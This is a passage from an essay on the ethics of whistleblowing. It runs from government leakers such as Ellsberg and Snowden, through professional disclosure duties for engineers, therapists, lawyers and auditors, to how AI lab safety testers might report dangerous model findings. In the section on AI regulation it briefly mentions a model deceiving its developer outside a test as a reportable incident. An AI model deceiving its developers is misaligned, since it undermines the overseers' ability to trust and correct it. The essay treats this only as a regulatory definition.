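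Governments also lawfully keep some secrets from the public. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that courts and legislatures have trouble policing this secrecy because they depend on the executive to explain why a secret matters. Unauthorised disclosure may therefore be the most effective check available. But Sagar worries that when officials leak, private people whom voters did not choose and cannot remove are in effect making vital decisions about national security. Sagar would accept a disclosure only if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear evidence and does not threaten public safety out of proportion to the abuse. Sagar also argues that leakers should identify themselves so that others can judge their motives.

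In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas calls such leaking "political vigilantism". She argues that something is wrong with even a harmless, patriotic leak, because citizens of a democracy have jointly settled who decides what stays secret, and the leaker takes over that decision. Spies do the same, but to weaken the state, whereas leakers want to challenge how it uses its power. Delmas finds the more familiar objections to leaking inadequate. One is that the leaker broke a promise, but how much a promise binds depends on what was promised. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, had sworn to defend the Constitution rather than to keep secrets, although Delmas grants that his job still carried a duty of confidentiality. Another objection is disloyalty, but people can break the law out of concern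 for their country. Leaks can also do harm, but some do very little, and careful editing reduces it.

Delmas does not think this wrong is always decisive. A leak can be justified when:

- the government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate;
- the leaker has tried lawful ways of making the information public, or has reason to think them useless; and
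- the leaker takes serious precautions against harm, such as editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them.

A defender of secrecy could answer that officials should not be weighing these things. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called some duties exclusionary, meaning that they give people a reason to act and also a reason to disregard opposing arguments. For example, a soldier who obeys only the orders that seem best on balance is not treating them as orders. Secrecy might work the same way, which would make it a much stricter version of an ordinary employee's duty to defer. Delmas replies that we claim the same exclusionary force for the law, yet we expect people to use their own judgment when a law demands something terrible.

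The reply shows only that the duty has exceptions, and leaves open who is competent to recognise them.

Delmas thinks deluded leakers pose almost no danger if they properly try lawful channels and limit the harm. That seems too hopeful, because a person who has misjudged the secret also decides whether the lawful channels are useless and which pages are safe to publish.

Snowden's case shows how hard the question about channels can be. Snowden did not try to go up the chain of command. But Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, had already complained to superiors, two inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. Drake later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped those charges just before the trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Delmas reasonably concludes that Snowden had grounds to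 expect no better. Bellaby (2018) points out in *The ethics of whistleblowing* that sending secrets to overseers who themselves work in secret has a further drawback, since it adds another layer of people whom the public cannot observe.

Philosophers also disagree about what a leak may reveal. Boot, in *Classified public whistleblowing*, agrees with Delmas that leaking classified information usurps a democratic decision, and adds that the official also does wrong by breaking a promise and breaching the duties of the role. But Boot would justify a leak only if it concerns grave government wrongdoing, whereas Delmas would also allow leaks about a lawful policy that the public ought to have debated. The difference matters for Snowden, since one federal judge found the surveillance programme probably unconstitutional and another upheld it. Delmas's view is stronger where a government conceals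 that a programme exists. A government can admit to collecting telephone records without explaining its methods, but if it hides even the collection, voters cannot decide whether it should continue. Boot's stricter test is safer for the operational details of a programme that voters already know about.

### When an official must speak

These arguments concern what officials are permitted to do. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, argues that civil servants can also have an obligation to disclose government wrongdoing because they are complicit in it. Few would dispute that someone who damages a neighbour's fence owes the neighbour a repair. Boot argues that officials who took part in the government's wrongdoing likewise owe a remedy, and that blowing the whistle may be the most effective one. Other reasons can outweigh the obligation, including harm to other people or to the public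 interest.

This resembles Davis's account, but an obligation to repair a wrong differs from an obligation to stop contributing to it. An official who can get the wrong corrected internally need not go to the press, and an official whose contribution ended years ago may still owe repair, because the people who suffered may still be waiting for the truth.

Complicity gives no duty to report to an official who had no part in the wrong, such as a clerk who notices a colleague in another section taking bribes. Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola's *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018) covers that case better, by treating reporting as part of holding a role in an organisation. People in public office receive powers for a purpose, and they must be able to account to one another for how they use them. The clerk therefore has to report the bribes as part of the job, and the organisation has to provide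 a safe way to do it. On this view whistleblowing takes much less heroism, which is an advantage because most officials are not heroes. The view offers less guidance about going to newspapers, because journalists are not among the officeholders who owe one another an account.

### What the official rules require

Government rules are closer to Ceva and Bocchiola's pattern than to the idea that the public is the true employer. The ethics principles for the US executive branch state that employees "shall disclose waste, fraud, abuse, and corruption to appropriate authorities". The duty is firm and its threshold is low, since waste need not endanger anyone. But employees must report to an appropriate authority, such as an inspector general, and the principle creates no duty to tell the public.

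Under the UK Civil Service Code, civil servants who think they are being asked to break the code should first raise it with a line manager or a nominated officer who advises on such concerns. If the response is unreasonable, they may go to the independent Civil Service Commission. They should report evidence of crime to the police or another appropriate regulator. If none of this resolves the matter and they still cannot carry out their instructions, they should resign. The code also forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. The scientist with the water results could therefore resign and still be forbidden to tell the press about them.

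Britain is now close to giving officials a legal duty of candour through the proposed Hillsborough Law, named after the 1989 stadium crush in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. Police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reported that the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. On 26 November, UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as before the House of Lords. ExecProsec's campaign petition, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of a vote on whether to cover MPs and peers more fully.

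Officials would owe this candour mainly to inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) say that an official who may hold relevant information must first notify the inquiry, then provide what it asks for once it sends a written direction. The July version of the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* adds that officials must point out especially significant information, correct earlier errors and act without favour to their own position or anyone else's. Someone who fails to comply, intending to obstruct the inquiry, could go to prison for up to two years.

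Boisjoly encountered the problem the British rule addresses when company attorneys told Thiokol's witnesses to volunteer nothing. Under a similar rule, a public official who followed that advice could have committed a crime. But the rule would not have helped Boisjoly on the night before the launch, when there was no inquiry to notify.

Other parts of the bill apply before a disaster. Public authorities would have to adopt codes under which staff are expected to be candid in all matters relating to their work. A separate offence covers officials who mislead the public through serious dishonesty, including concealment, if this causes or could cause harm. An official who drafted a false statement about the water might commit that offence, but a colleague who only knew it was false probably would not.

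The bill would not permit leaks either. The duty of candour does not require anyone to break another law, and Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* notes that the Official Secrets Act stays in force. Intelligence staff would hand protected material to the head of their service, who would then have to deal with the inquiry. The bill requires authorities to explain their whistleblowing procedures. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Third sitting)*, a minister declined an amendment meant to make officials feel safe to disclose, saying it was not clear enough about what authorities would have to do. An official could therefore face prison for withholding a document from an inquiry and also for giving the same document to a reporter.

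### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, commissioned a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had earlier worked on the war at the Pentagon, contributed to it. In October 1969 he began photocopying the study, later known as the Pentagon Papers. He offered it to several senators, but they would not make it public. He then approached *The New York Times*, which began publishing it on 13 June 1971.

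The Pentagon Papers showed that successive governments had misled the public about the Vietnam War. In 1964, for example, President Lyndon Johnson campaigned as the candidate who would avoid a wider war while officials were drawing up plans to bomb North Vietnam. This kind of case best supports the view that Ellsberg, by going to the public, reported to his true employer, because voters had made a choice about the war without facts that the government had.

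But the decision to keep the study secret in 1971 belonged to Richard Nixon's government, which voters had elected after most of these events. Ellsberg overruled that decision, so Sagar's worry about private judgment applies. Still, several things count in Ellsberg's favour. His evidence was the government's own documents, most of them several years old. He had gone to elected representatives first. He withheld the volumes on diplomatic negotiations because releasing them might have disrupted peace efforts, and within weeks he publicly admitted what he had done.

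Delmas considers the leak justified and notes that no evidence ever confirmed the government's claim that it endangered troops. Ellsberg, however, could not have been certain in 1971 that it wouldn't. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complained that the leak undermined confidence in the government. Delmas answers that this is no loss when the government has not earned that confidence. This seems right about the deception itself, but Delmas also concedes that distrust can spread from one agency to others that did nothing wrong.

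Boot's account can explain why Ellsberg might have had a duty to disclose as well as a permission, since he had helped carry out the policy and so had something to put right. On Ceva and Bocchiola's account, his approach to the senators is easier to defend than his approach to the newspaper, because senators are officeholders with the power to demand an explanation. When they declined to act, accountability inside the government had failed, and it seems that only the public could have restored it.

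The courts never decided whether Ellsberg was justified. On 30 June 1971 the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to go on publishing, but Ellsberg still faced charges that could have brought 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed them in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. In *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, Boot argues that people in Ellsberg's position should not rely on an individual right to leak, and prefers a justification defence, in which defendants admit breaking the law and argue that the circumstances made it right.

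Ellsberg and Snowden are awkward cases for any theory of disclosure that depends on who the employer is. When Ellsberg copied the Pentagon Papers, he worked for the RAND Corporation, a private non-profit research institute with government contracts. Snowden also worked for a private contractor. Both had much the same duties of secrecy as a civil servant, because the government had trusted them with its secrets, and the public had the same interest in what they knew. If an argument for disclosure applies to a Pentagon employee, it should not fail merely because the person has a private employer.

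### The official and the private reviewer

Besides having a different employer from Ellsberg, the lab's tester knows secrets that belong to the company, and the managers who want to keep them hold no public office.

| | Public official | Private employee in a public-interest role |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Law, and an office that exists to serve the public | A contract, and what the employer has told others about the role |
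| Who may overrule them | Ministers or agency heads, who answer to elected bodies | Managers and the board, who usually answer to the owners |
| Democratic remedies | Elections, legislative inquiries, requests for official records | New laws, and regulators where they have power over the risk |
| Secrecy rules | Service rules, and criminal law for classified information | Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law |
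| Penalties for disclosure | Dismissal, and prison for some leaks | Dismissal and a lawsuit, with prosecution less common |

The duty to disclose risks externally is stronger for private employees than for public servants insofar as it depends on who may overrule them. A minister who decides that a risk is acceptable has some authority from the people who will bear it, but a lab's managers have none, however competent they are. A tester at the lab who takes an alarming result to a regulator moves the decision closer to people with a public mandate, so the charge of political vigilantism doesn't apply.

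The lab could argue that by passing no law against releasing the model, the legislature left that decision to companies, and this may well be true. But it doesn't show that the legislature also chose not to know what companies find. Lawmakers can hardly judge whether they need a law if the people who know about the danger keep it from them.

Voters can dismiss a government, and a legislative committee can summon a minister, though neither helps much if nobody knows what to ask. People who distrust an AI lab cannot vote out its board, and where no regulator can demand test results, an employee's disclosure may be the only way outsiders can learn of them. The July version of the British bill would narrow this gap slightly. Its duty of candour extends to private bodies that had health and safety responsibilities towards the people affected by an incident, and to direct contractors of public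 authorities whose work had a significant effect on the public. A lab that supplied a model to a public hospital might be covered, but only after something had gone wrong and an inquiry had begun.

The private employee's duty is narrower than the official's. An official has reason to report wasted money because it is the public's money, and Delmas would sometimes let officials reveal lawful policies so that citizens can debate them. A lab's wasted money is mainly its investors' concern, and its lawful plans are usually its own business. The tester's duty arises only from a serious danger to outsiders or a false assurance that outsiders rely on. Its basis is also less secure. Civil servants already have a duty to report wrongdoing under official codes, whereas the tester has to show that the lab created a role of independent judgment and let other people depend on it.

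Private employees who disclose risks generally face lighter formal penalties than public servants do. Few testers risk anything like the 115 years in prison that Daniel Ellsberg faced, so fear of prison is a weaker excuse for silence in a company than in an intelligence agency. But public servants have little protection from ordinary reprisals. According to Oxford Political Review's *Breaking Ranks* (2026), about four in five Australian public servants who blow the whistle report harassment, dismissal or disciplinary action.

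A private employee's information can be as dangerous to disclose as many state secrets. If test results show how a model could help someone make a weapon, the tester would need to take the same care with them as a leaker of classified documents.

The tester also loses this advantage over the official if public authorities have already made the decision. Suppose a regulator with power over the risk has seen the tester's full results, understood the objection and allowed the release. A tester who then goes to the newspapers is overruling the regulator as well as the managers, and would have to justify the disclosure much as Ellsberg did.

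## What engineers, doctors, lawyers and auditors must disclose

In 1999 Britain's foreign secretary, Robin Cook, hesitated over NATO's planned intervention in Kosovo because his lawyers had advised that it would be illegal. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, told him to get new lawyers. Breakey and Sampford use this exchange in *Employed Professionals' Ethical Responsibilities in Public Service and Private Enterprise* to show the position of a professional with a powerful employer. Cook's lawyers had a duty to describe the law accurately, and their advice conflicted with what the government's ally wanted. No court was likely to rule on the matter, so little except the lawyers' own ethics protected the advice.

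Breakey and Sampford think that when a profession's code conflicts with an employer's aims, employed professionals should put the code first in their profession's "constitutive activity", the work that makes it that profession. For accountants, this is giving a true and fair account of a company's finances. In other decisions, such as which services a hospital should offer, its doctors should combine their code with the hospital's legitimate goals.

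They give five reasons for this priority, each from a different theory of professional duty:

- Clients and outsiders are often as vulnerable to an employed professional as to one in private practice.
- Courts and markets work only if nearly all professionals keep to their roles, whoever pays them.
- An employer cannot claim integrity in public while making its professionals break their word.
- Society gives professions privileges, often a legal monopoly, in return for ethical conduct, and an employer who wants the service has to accept those terms.
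- Professionals take pride in work done well, which they cannot get from work done dishonestly, and employers benefit from that pride.

Breakey and Sampford reject the objection that a professional's employment contract overrides the code. They say they know of no employment contract that requires a professional to breach the code, and that courts would narrow or strike out a term that did. They think an employer who makes staff choose between the job and their integrity has not earned loyalty. They also consider Milton Friedman's view that a company's managers should maximise profits, but Friedman expected companies to respect the law and ethical custom, which surely includes a profession's established code.

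Giving a professional code priority over an employment contract doesn't settle what a professional must disclose. Few employers would write a contract that orders an accountant to falsify the accounts, but they do ask for confidentiality, and professional codes require it too. Breakey and Sampford themselves say that a lawyer must keep a client's secrets even when the public would benefit from knowing them. The code's priority therefore protects an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts, but whether the accountant must tell anyone about them depends on the profession's rules, which vary a great deal between professions.

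### Engineers and computing professionals

The US code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) places public safety first and also requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers. When someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". If an employer insists that an engineer sign plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

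This rule is demanding because it applies even if the engineer cannot show that an accident is likely or that reporting the danger will prevent it, both of which would matter under De George's conditions. But the code does not specify which authority to notify. Under today's wording, Boisjoly would have had a duty to notify someone on the night before the Challenger launch. His employer and NASA already knew his view, so he would have had to work out for himself who else was appropriate.

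The code's confidentiality rules are also unclear. One clause forbids engineers to reveal information without consent, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. A later clause forbids them to disclose an employer's confidential business or technical information, with no exception. An anxious engineer might read the later clause as cancelling the exception, which would leave the duty to notify with almost no effect, because an engineer can hardly warn an outside authority about a dangerous design without describing it.

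The NSPE can hold only its own members to the code. State licensing boards have their own rules and can discipline engineers who break them, but many engineers in American industry work without a licence.

The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) explicitly covers AI and requires "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them often or not deploy it. Computing professionals must also report any sign that a system could cause harm. According to the code, whistleblowing "may be necessary" when the people in charge fail to respond, but careless reports can also do harm.

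The duty to report has a very low threshold, but individuals decide for themselves whether to blow the whistle. A professional may disclose confidential information only when it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, and only to "appropriate authorities". The lab's tester could argue that releasing a model with a known serious danger breaches the code's rule against causing harm, and that the test results are evidence of the breach. The managers would reply that they had weighed the danger and found it tolerable. The code has no procedure for resolving that disagreement before the release.

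Its sanctions are also weak. The ACM complaints procedure applies only to members of the association and its special interest groups, and nobody needs to be a member to work at an AI lab.

### Psychotherapists

Psychotherapists have a much stronger duty, which a court created. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him and let him go. According to her parents' later complaint, the psychologist's superior then directed that nobody take further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

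In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty applies if the therapist recognised the danger or should have by the profession's standards. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the potential victim, call the police or do something else. The court said that patient confidentiality must give way when disclosure is needed to prevent danger to others.

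A dissenting judge feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, who would then be less able to treat violent people. Therapists also protested that they could not predict violence well. The majority replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession. California's legislature later limited the duty to serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and some other states allow therapists to warn but do not require it.

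Most AI risks would fall outside that limit. A tester who finds that a model can help someone make a weapon doesn't know who will use it or against whom, so there is no particular person to warn. The court's reasoning still helps the tester a little. If a promise of secrecy that helps a patient get medical treatment can be broken to prevent danger, a promise to a company, which doesn't serve that purpose, should not be absolute either.

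Doctors generally have a more routine duty to report certain infectious diseases to health authorities. The law specifies the diseases, so doctors don't have to decide in each case whether the danger to the public outweighs the patient's privacy.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association writes model rules for lawyers, which each US state adapts. Missouri's version of the confidentiality rule, Rule 1.6 in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), lets a lawyer reveal a client's information as far as necessary to prevent death or substantial bodily harm that is reasonably certain to occur. The rule does not require disclosure, so a lawyer who is sure that a client's product will kill people can keep quiet without breaking it.

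Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13*, which applies when the client is an organisation, a company's lawyer who learns of a serious violation of law must normally refer it upwards, if necessary to the board. If the board does not deal with a clear violation, and the violation is reasonably certain to cause substantial injury to the organisation itself, the lawyer may reveal information that Rule 1.6 would otherwise protect, but only as much as is necessary to prevent that injury. If a factory is illegally poisoning its neighbours, disclosure under this rule therefore depends on the harm that lawsuits might do to the company, not on the neighbours' illness.

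Some jurisdictions permit lawyers to disclose less. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* allows disclosure outside the organisation only to the extent that Rule 1.6 permits it. The D.C. Bar explains that the District of Columbia's version does not permit disclosure beyond Rule 1.6 either.

The model rule also contains an exception that seems to contradict MacDougall. According to *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023), the wider permission does not cover information a lawyer gains while investigating an alleged violation for the organisation, or defending it against a claim about one. A lawyer whose job is to look for wrongdoing therefore has less freedom to disclose it than one who finds it during other work, such as drafting a lease. This is probably because few companies would commission an honest investigation if the investigator could disclose the results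 outside the company.

A lab could say the same about its testers. But the exception removes only the permission to disclose that is meant to protect the company. An investigating lawyer who discovers that people are reasonably certain to die may still disclose the danger under Rule 1.6. The tester's worry is also about harm to outsiders, so Rule 1.6 is the better comparison, although few testers could say that deaths were reasonably certain.

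Lawyers who advise companies on US securities filings have further duties under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Part 205 rules (SEC, 2012). A lawyer who has credible evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer if a prudent and competent lawyer could not reasonably dismiss it. The chief legal officer must inquire into the evidence and, if they find no violation, explain why. If the lawyer gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must take the evidence to the board's audit committee or, if there is none, to other independent directors or the full board. CustomsMobile's *Issuer as client* shows that the duty to report was still in place in 2025.

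At that point the duty ends. The lawyer may tell the SEC without the company's consent, for example to prevent a violation that would probably cause investors substantial financial injury, but GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel* confirms that nothing in the rule requires it. Lawyers who investigate the reported evidence count as practising before the SEC, so they have this permission too. A lawyer who breaks the rules can face civil penalties, censure or a ban on practising before the SEC.

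In November 2002 the SEC had also proposed requiring outside lawyers, in some cases, to resign and notify the SEC when a board failed to act. Lawyers objected, as therapists had, that clients would stop confiding in them. The SEC never adopted the requirement.

### Auditors and pension advisers

Auditors do have to report to the regulator. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 15*, an audit firm that finds a likely illegal act must inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. The firm must report its conclusions to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company fails to correct it, and that failure is serious enough to affect the audit report or make the firm resign.

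The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns. Congress thus prevented auditors from avoiding disclosure by quietly resigning, as an ethics reviewer or a British civil servant can. No private party can sue the audit firm over the findings in its report, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one.

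These reports are rare, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of an SEC notice. Companies may fix their problems because they know what will happen if they don't, or auditors may avoid reaching conclusions that would force them to report a client. It is impossible to tell which from the number of reports alone.

Auditors' working conditions also make the duty easier to perform. The company's independent directors appoint and oversee the audit firm, the partner in charge must change after five years, and the firm may not sell the client most other services. The tester, by contrast, probably reports to someone who wants the model released.

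Britain's duty to report problems in pension schemes is broader still. The *Pensions Act 2004* requires a written report when someone has reasonable cause to believe that a scheme has breached a legal duty and that the breach is likely to be materially significant to the regulator. The people who must report include employers, professional advisers and anyone else involved in running a scheme, whether or not they hold a licence or belong to a profession.

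The Pensions Regulator's *Who must report* explains that the duty to report breaches overrides confidentiality, including an employee's duty of confidentiality to an employer, but not the privilege that protects legal advice. The duty also covers breaches outside a person's own role, so an administrator who notices a breach in somebody else's work must report it. The regulator's *How to report* (2024) says that people should not wait for others to report first. Anyone who fails to report and has no reasonable excuse can face a civil penalty. The duty has featured in enforcement, and the regulator's *Link Pension Trustees Ltd in relation to McDonald’s Franchisees Pension Scheme* lists it among the matters at issue, alongside duties to obtain audited accounts and send members statements of their likely pensions.

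### Where required disclosures go

| Who | Trigger | Required or allowed | Recipient | Overrides confidentiality? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers under the NSPE code | Someone overrules the engineer and life or property is in danger | Required | Employer or client, and any "appropriate" authority | Yes, on the better reading | The society, for members only |
| Computing professionals under the ACM code | Signs of a risk that might cause harm | Reporting required, whistleblowing left to judgment | Leaders, then "appropriate authorities" | For evidence of a breach of law, internal rules or the code | Complaints procedure, for members only |
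| Psychotherapists in California | Serious threat of violence to an identifiable person | Required | Usually the victim and the police | Yes | Lawsuits |
| Lawyers under Rule 1.6 | Reasonably certain death or serious injury | Allowed | Whoever can help prevent it | Yes | None for staying silent |
| Lawyers under Rule 1.13 | Clear violation of law that will injure the organisation | Required up to the board, allowed outside | The board, then whoever can help prevent the injury | Yes, but not in every state | Professional discipline |
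| Lawyers under Part 205 | Credible evidence of a material violation | Required up to the board, allowed outside | The board, then the SEC | Yes, for disclosure to the SEC | SEC penalties or a practice ban |
| Auditors under Section 10A | Uncorrected illegal act that affects the accounts | Required | The board, then the SEC | Yes | SEC penalties |
| People involved in UK pension schemes | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant breach of law | Required | The Pensions Regulator | Yes, except for legal privilege | Civil penalties |

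None of these rules requires anyone to go to the press or the public. Auditors and people in pension schemes who are legally required to disclose something externally must report it to a regulator named in the law. Therapists warn the specific person at risk, who can take precautions, or the police. Of the compulsory duties, the one in the engineers' code is the least clear about who must be told, and it is also among the hardest to enforce.

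A low threshold for reporting is tolerable when reports go to a regulator, which can dismiss a false alarm quietly. If pension administrators instead announced in a newspaper every breach they had reasonable cause to suspect, members might panic about schemes that turned out to be sound. Naming the recipient also makes the duty easier to enforce. The SEC can check whether it received an auditor's report by a given day, but proving that an engineer had failed to tell an "appropriate" authority would be much harder.

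Auditors and people in pension schemes report breaches of law, so they don't have to decide how much danger the public should accept. The legislature decided that when it wrote the law. Rules based on danger itself tend to permit disclosure rather than require it, as Rule 1.6 does, or to apply only when there is an obvious victim. The engineers' code is an exception, but it has less force. A tester with a duty to report only breaches of law might not have to report a dangerous model, because releasing it may be legal.

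### What carries over to AI safety staff

Breakey and Sampford define a profession partly by an organisation that sets standards and controls who may join. AI safety staff have no such organisation, so a lab may hire anyone to test its models, and no professional body can strike off a tester who hides a result. Some employees have duties through other affiliations. A lab's lawyer is still bound by a lawyer's duties, and a programmer who has joined the ACM has accepted its code. But a tester without such affiliations may have none of these duties.

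Testing is not a profession, which weakens some of Breakey and Sampford's five reasons more than others. People outside the lab are vulnerable to a tester's mistakes whether or not the tester has a licence. If the public or a regulator relies on the lab's tests, the system works only if testers report honestly. A lab that advertises its safety work would be hypocritical if it made testers falsify their findings. But society has given testers no monopoly, so they have made no bargain with it, and their young field has fewer shared traditions to take pride in. Overall, the argument for honest testing survives fairly well, but the argument that testers have already accepted a professional duty to disclose does not.

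If a company dismisses an auditor for refusing to approve its accounts, the next auditor has to apply the same standards. Breakey and Sampford cite Davis's point that belonging to a profession keeps a person's ethics from becoming a disadvantage in the job market. But a lab that dislikes one tester's threshold for danger can hire someone with a higher one, without either tester breaking a professional rule.

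Professional standards also help settle when evidence is strong enough to justify disclosure. Part 205 depends on what a prudent and competent lawyer would conclude, and lawyers have a large body of law and practice to consult. Two competent testers, by contrast, may disagree about whether the same results show that a model is dangerous. A tester who discloses therefore has to defend the decision as a personal judgment, while an auditor could appeal to the profession's standards.

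Still, the tester can borrow the order of steps: put the finding in writing, take it to the person responsible, ask for reasons if that person rejects it, and then go to the board. If the board doesn't respond properly, the next step is an outside body able to check the finding. A lab could adopt this procedure now, including the rule that whoever rejects a finding must explain why. But neither the tester nor the lab's policy can supply the statutory protection that lets an auditor or a pension adviser report without breaching a duty of confidence.

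### Proposals to regulate AI developers

The main laws and proposals of 2025 placed duties on AI companies rather than on the individuals who work for them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they had to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act exempted the reports from public records requests, so sensitive information went to officials but not to the public, as in the older professions. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

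The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to comply. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Technology companies objected to the American state laws mainly because they feared different rules in every state.

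Critics on the other side object that duties to report incidents come too late. Most of the incidents California defines involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But if the tester's model only gives dangerous answers during a test before release, there may be no incident to report. The company also initially decides whether an event qualifies, so the managers who overruled the tester might make that decision.

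In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a licence. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a US Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced models. An official evaluator would then see the danger without relying on a company employee to disclose it. Critics usually object that government testing would delay useful products and that the government might lack the staff to do it well. Even capable official testers could miss what a lab's own people had learned over months of working with a model.

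Licensing individuals is another possibility, but computing's experience with it is discouraging. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed the idea the following year, saying it was premature and would not make software more reliable. A national licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013, and the organisers discontinued it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so few engineers had reason to get one. An exam in AI safety would be harder to write because the methods are newer and change faster. Many of the people who would have to write it also work for the labs, and they might set standards that their employers' models already met.

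An easier course may be to follow the pension rules, which attach a duty to a person's position and don't require an established profession. A legislature could require anyone whose job includes assessing a model's dangers, whatever their training, to report certain findings to a named regulator. The law would still need to state clearly what triggers a report. One trigger could be a serious breach of the safety framework that California's Act required large developers to publish and follow. Testers would then report that the lab had broken its own rules, which is easier to establish than that a risk is too high.

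Labs might respond by writing frameworks so vague that they are almost impossible to breach, so the regulator would need some power over their content. The regulator might also receive many trivial reports. Pension officials have dealt with that risk by publishing guidance on which problems are significant enough to report. The Pensions Regulator's *Decision to report*, for example, explains that teething problems with a new system are not usually significant, but might be if their effects are severe.

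A harder problem is that a lab could avoid the duty by testing less or by keeping testers away from worrying results. A company cannot avoid an audit this way, because the law requires one. A duty on AI testers to report would therefore have to come with a duty on labs to test and to give testers the access they need.

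## Which AI lab jobs include judging the public interest

A law that tied a duty to a person's position would have to specify the positions, and job titles at AI labs are a poor guide. One "alignment researcher" may spend the year deciding whether models are safe to release, while another never considers the question. What matters is whether the job is a public-interest role, meaning that its duties include reaching an independent judgment about risks to the public. Such a role has four marks:

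- The post requires the holder to judge risks to people outside the company.
- The company means that judgment to be independent of its commercial aims.
- The company tells the public or regulators that it relies on such judgments.
- The holder has access to evidence that outsiders lack.

An employee in such a role doesn't have to defer to managers about the risk, and outsiders who rely on the employee's judgment can't check it without the evidence. Each of these features is a matter of degree, so some jobs will be borderline.

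### Evidence from the labs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, which has to estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. One threshold concerns models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make chemical or biological weapons. Deciding how much help is significant requires judgment because no test score can settle it.

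The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that labs rarely state their thresholds in numbers. This leaves outsiders unsure what would trigger stronger safeguards. Vague thresholds also enlarge the evaluator's role, because an employee who decides whether the help is "significant" is judging how much danger the public will face, rather than only measuring a score against a fixed limit.

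Written evidence of independence from commercial aims is harder to find. Anthropic wants its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and it admits that safety goals can conflict with commercial priorities. But its detailed rules on conflicts of interest apply to outside reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. The employees who draft the reports depend on the company for their salaries, and many probably own shares in it. The evidence that an internal post is independent consists mostly of the company's promise of candour and what the employee learned from the job description and the hiring manager.

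An adviser's judgment can be independent even if managers can overrule it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the risks of new models. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. These are weaknesses in how the companies make decisions. Advisers lose their independence when managers can alter the advice itself, for example by rewriting an evaluator's conclusion or promoting only evaluators who find few problems.

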